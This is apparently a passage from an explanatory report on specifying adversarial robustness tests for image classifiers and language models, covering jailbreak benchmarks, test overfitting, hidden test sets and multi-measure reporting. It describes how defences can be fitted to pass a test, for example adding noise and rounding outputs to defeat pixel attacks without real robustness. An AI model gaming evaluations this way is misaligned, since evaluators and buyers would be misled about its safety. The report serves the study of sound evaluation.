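| MLCommons v0.5 | Prompts from a safety benchmark | Those prompts with known jailbreaks applied | None | Automated evaluator | Fixed collection of attacks |
| FAR.AI's Standard and leaderboard | Harmful requests | Combinations of popular techniques | None | Automated judges | Estimated cost |

### One complete specification

Suppose a buyer requires a classifier of small photographs to score at least 75%. The second column of the next table fills in all five entries of the specification. The buyer tests the network that Bartoldson and colleagues used to set their record. It classifies 93.7% of unaltered images correctly but scores 73.71% under this specification, so it fails. Each row of the table then changes only one of the five entries.

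| Entry | Specification | Changed to | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting input | All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images | Only images the network gets right unaltered | 78.7%, pass |
| Allowed set | Any change to pixel values within the radius | The same, plus small rotations and shifts | 73.71% or lower, fail |
| Closeness | ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 | ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 | 10% or lower, fail |
| Judge | The dataset's label | People discard altered images that no longer match it | 79.49%, pass |
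| Search effort | AutoAttack | One random change per image | Probably near 93.7%, pass |

Three of the five changes turn a fail into a pass, although the network stays the same. The 78.7% is the number of images the network still classifies correctly under attack (7,371) divided by the number it classifies correctly without the attack (9,370). At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image plain grey, so no classifier could score more than 10%.

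Even with all five entries filled in, two testers could disagree, because the specification leaves open whether an altered image must be storable in an ordinary image file. In the cat-and-dog example at a radius of 2.6/255, a tester who allows any pixel value will turn the cat into a dog, while one who allows only whole steps of 1/255 will report that the classifier is robust.

### Fitting the test, or choosing it

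The more exactly a test is specified, the easier it is to build a model that passes it and does little else. Brown and colleagues showed this on their own warm-up with a few lines of code that stopped both pixel attacks by adding random noise to each picture and rounding the network's output to 0 or 1. One attack moves in small steps along the decision boundary, which the noise shifted at every step. The other estimates slopes from small differences in the output, which the rounding removed. The network itself was no better at recognising birds. The code did not stop attacks that used rotations and shifts, because there the test tries the possible versions.

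Developers can also fit a test without meaning to. Suppose a developer runs 20 versions of a language model on a public test of 1,000 prompts, and each version would fail on 5% of all prompts of this kind. By chance, their failure rates on the test will typically differ from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points. If the versions vary independently, the best one will fail on only about 3.7% of the test prompts. The developer will naturally release that version, but it will still fail on 5% of new prompts.

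A broad rule avoids this, but then the result depends on who does the testing. Two firms could both claim to test for resilience under Article 15 but fill in the five entries differently, and a developer could hire the one whose test its model passes. Choosing the judge is difficult even when everything else is fixed. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* ranked language models by how often they gave seriously harmful answers to 1,000 prompts. Scale AI wrote its own definitions of harm, and for milder cases it took what it saw as the median position among developers. It said that it did not have the definitive answer, and it has listed the ranking as deprecated since January 2025.

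### Revising, hiding and combining tests

One remedy for models that have been fitted to a test is to keep changing the test. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, the organisers would have published all the attackers' pictures every week, and each new defence would have had to withstand all the earlier pictures. FAR.AI also plans to raise its Standard as attacks and defences develop. But scores from different versions are not comparable, because a lower score may only mean that the test has become harder. Testers can run old models on the new version if the developers still offer them.

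Another remedy is to keep part of the test secret. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a contest for attackers in which half of the final-phase score came from a driving model that the entrants couldn't see. MLCommons's safety benchmark has a public practice set and a hidden official set. But as Goel and colleagues explain, the prompts in the draft jailbreak benchmark come from the practice set, so a developer could already have trained on them.

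Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Automated judges make many mistakes, and outsiders who read the requests in some benchmarks found that some weren't harmful. Brown and colleagues planned a sensible compromise. They would have hidden only the ordinary pictures, which test whether a model abstains too often, and published every attack with the labellers' answers so that anyone could dispute a decision.

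Testers can also report several measures together, which makes it harder for a model to do well by sacrificing something the test doesn't measure. NIST recommends plotting accuracy against robustness and counting a new method as a clear improvement only if it is better on one and no worse on the other. By this rule, neither of the two best networks for CIFAR-10 is a clear improvement on the other, because the one from Amini and colleagues has higher ordinary accuracy and Wang's has higher reported robust accuracy. MLCommons reports safety with and without attacks as well as the gap between them, because the gap alone would make a model that was unsafe to begin with look better than it is.

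A buyer or regulator still has to combine several numbers into a yes-or-no decision, and the weights they use are as open to dispute as the choice of radius. But other people can see those weights and apply their own, which they can't do if a tester publishes only a single grade.

FAR.AI avoids some of these difficulties by treating its Standard as a minimum. A model that fails it is open to attacks that competitors already stop, no matter how many developers have trained their models to pass. Passing becomes less informative to a buyer each year as more developers prepare for the test. A minimum standard is enough for a government agency that wants to rule out the worst products, but not for a regulator who has to decide whether a system is resilient in the sense of Article 15.
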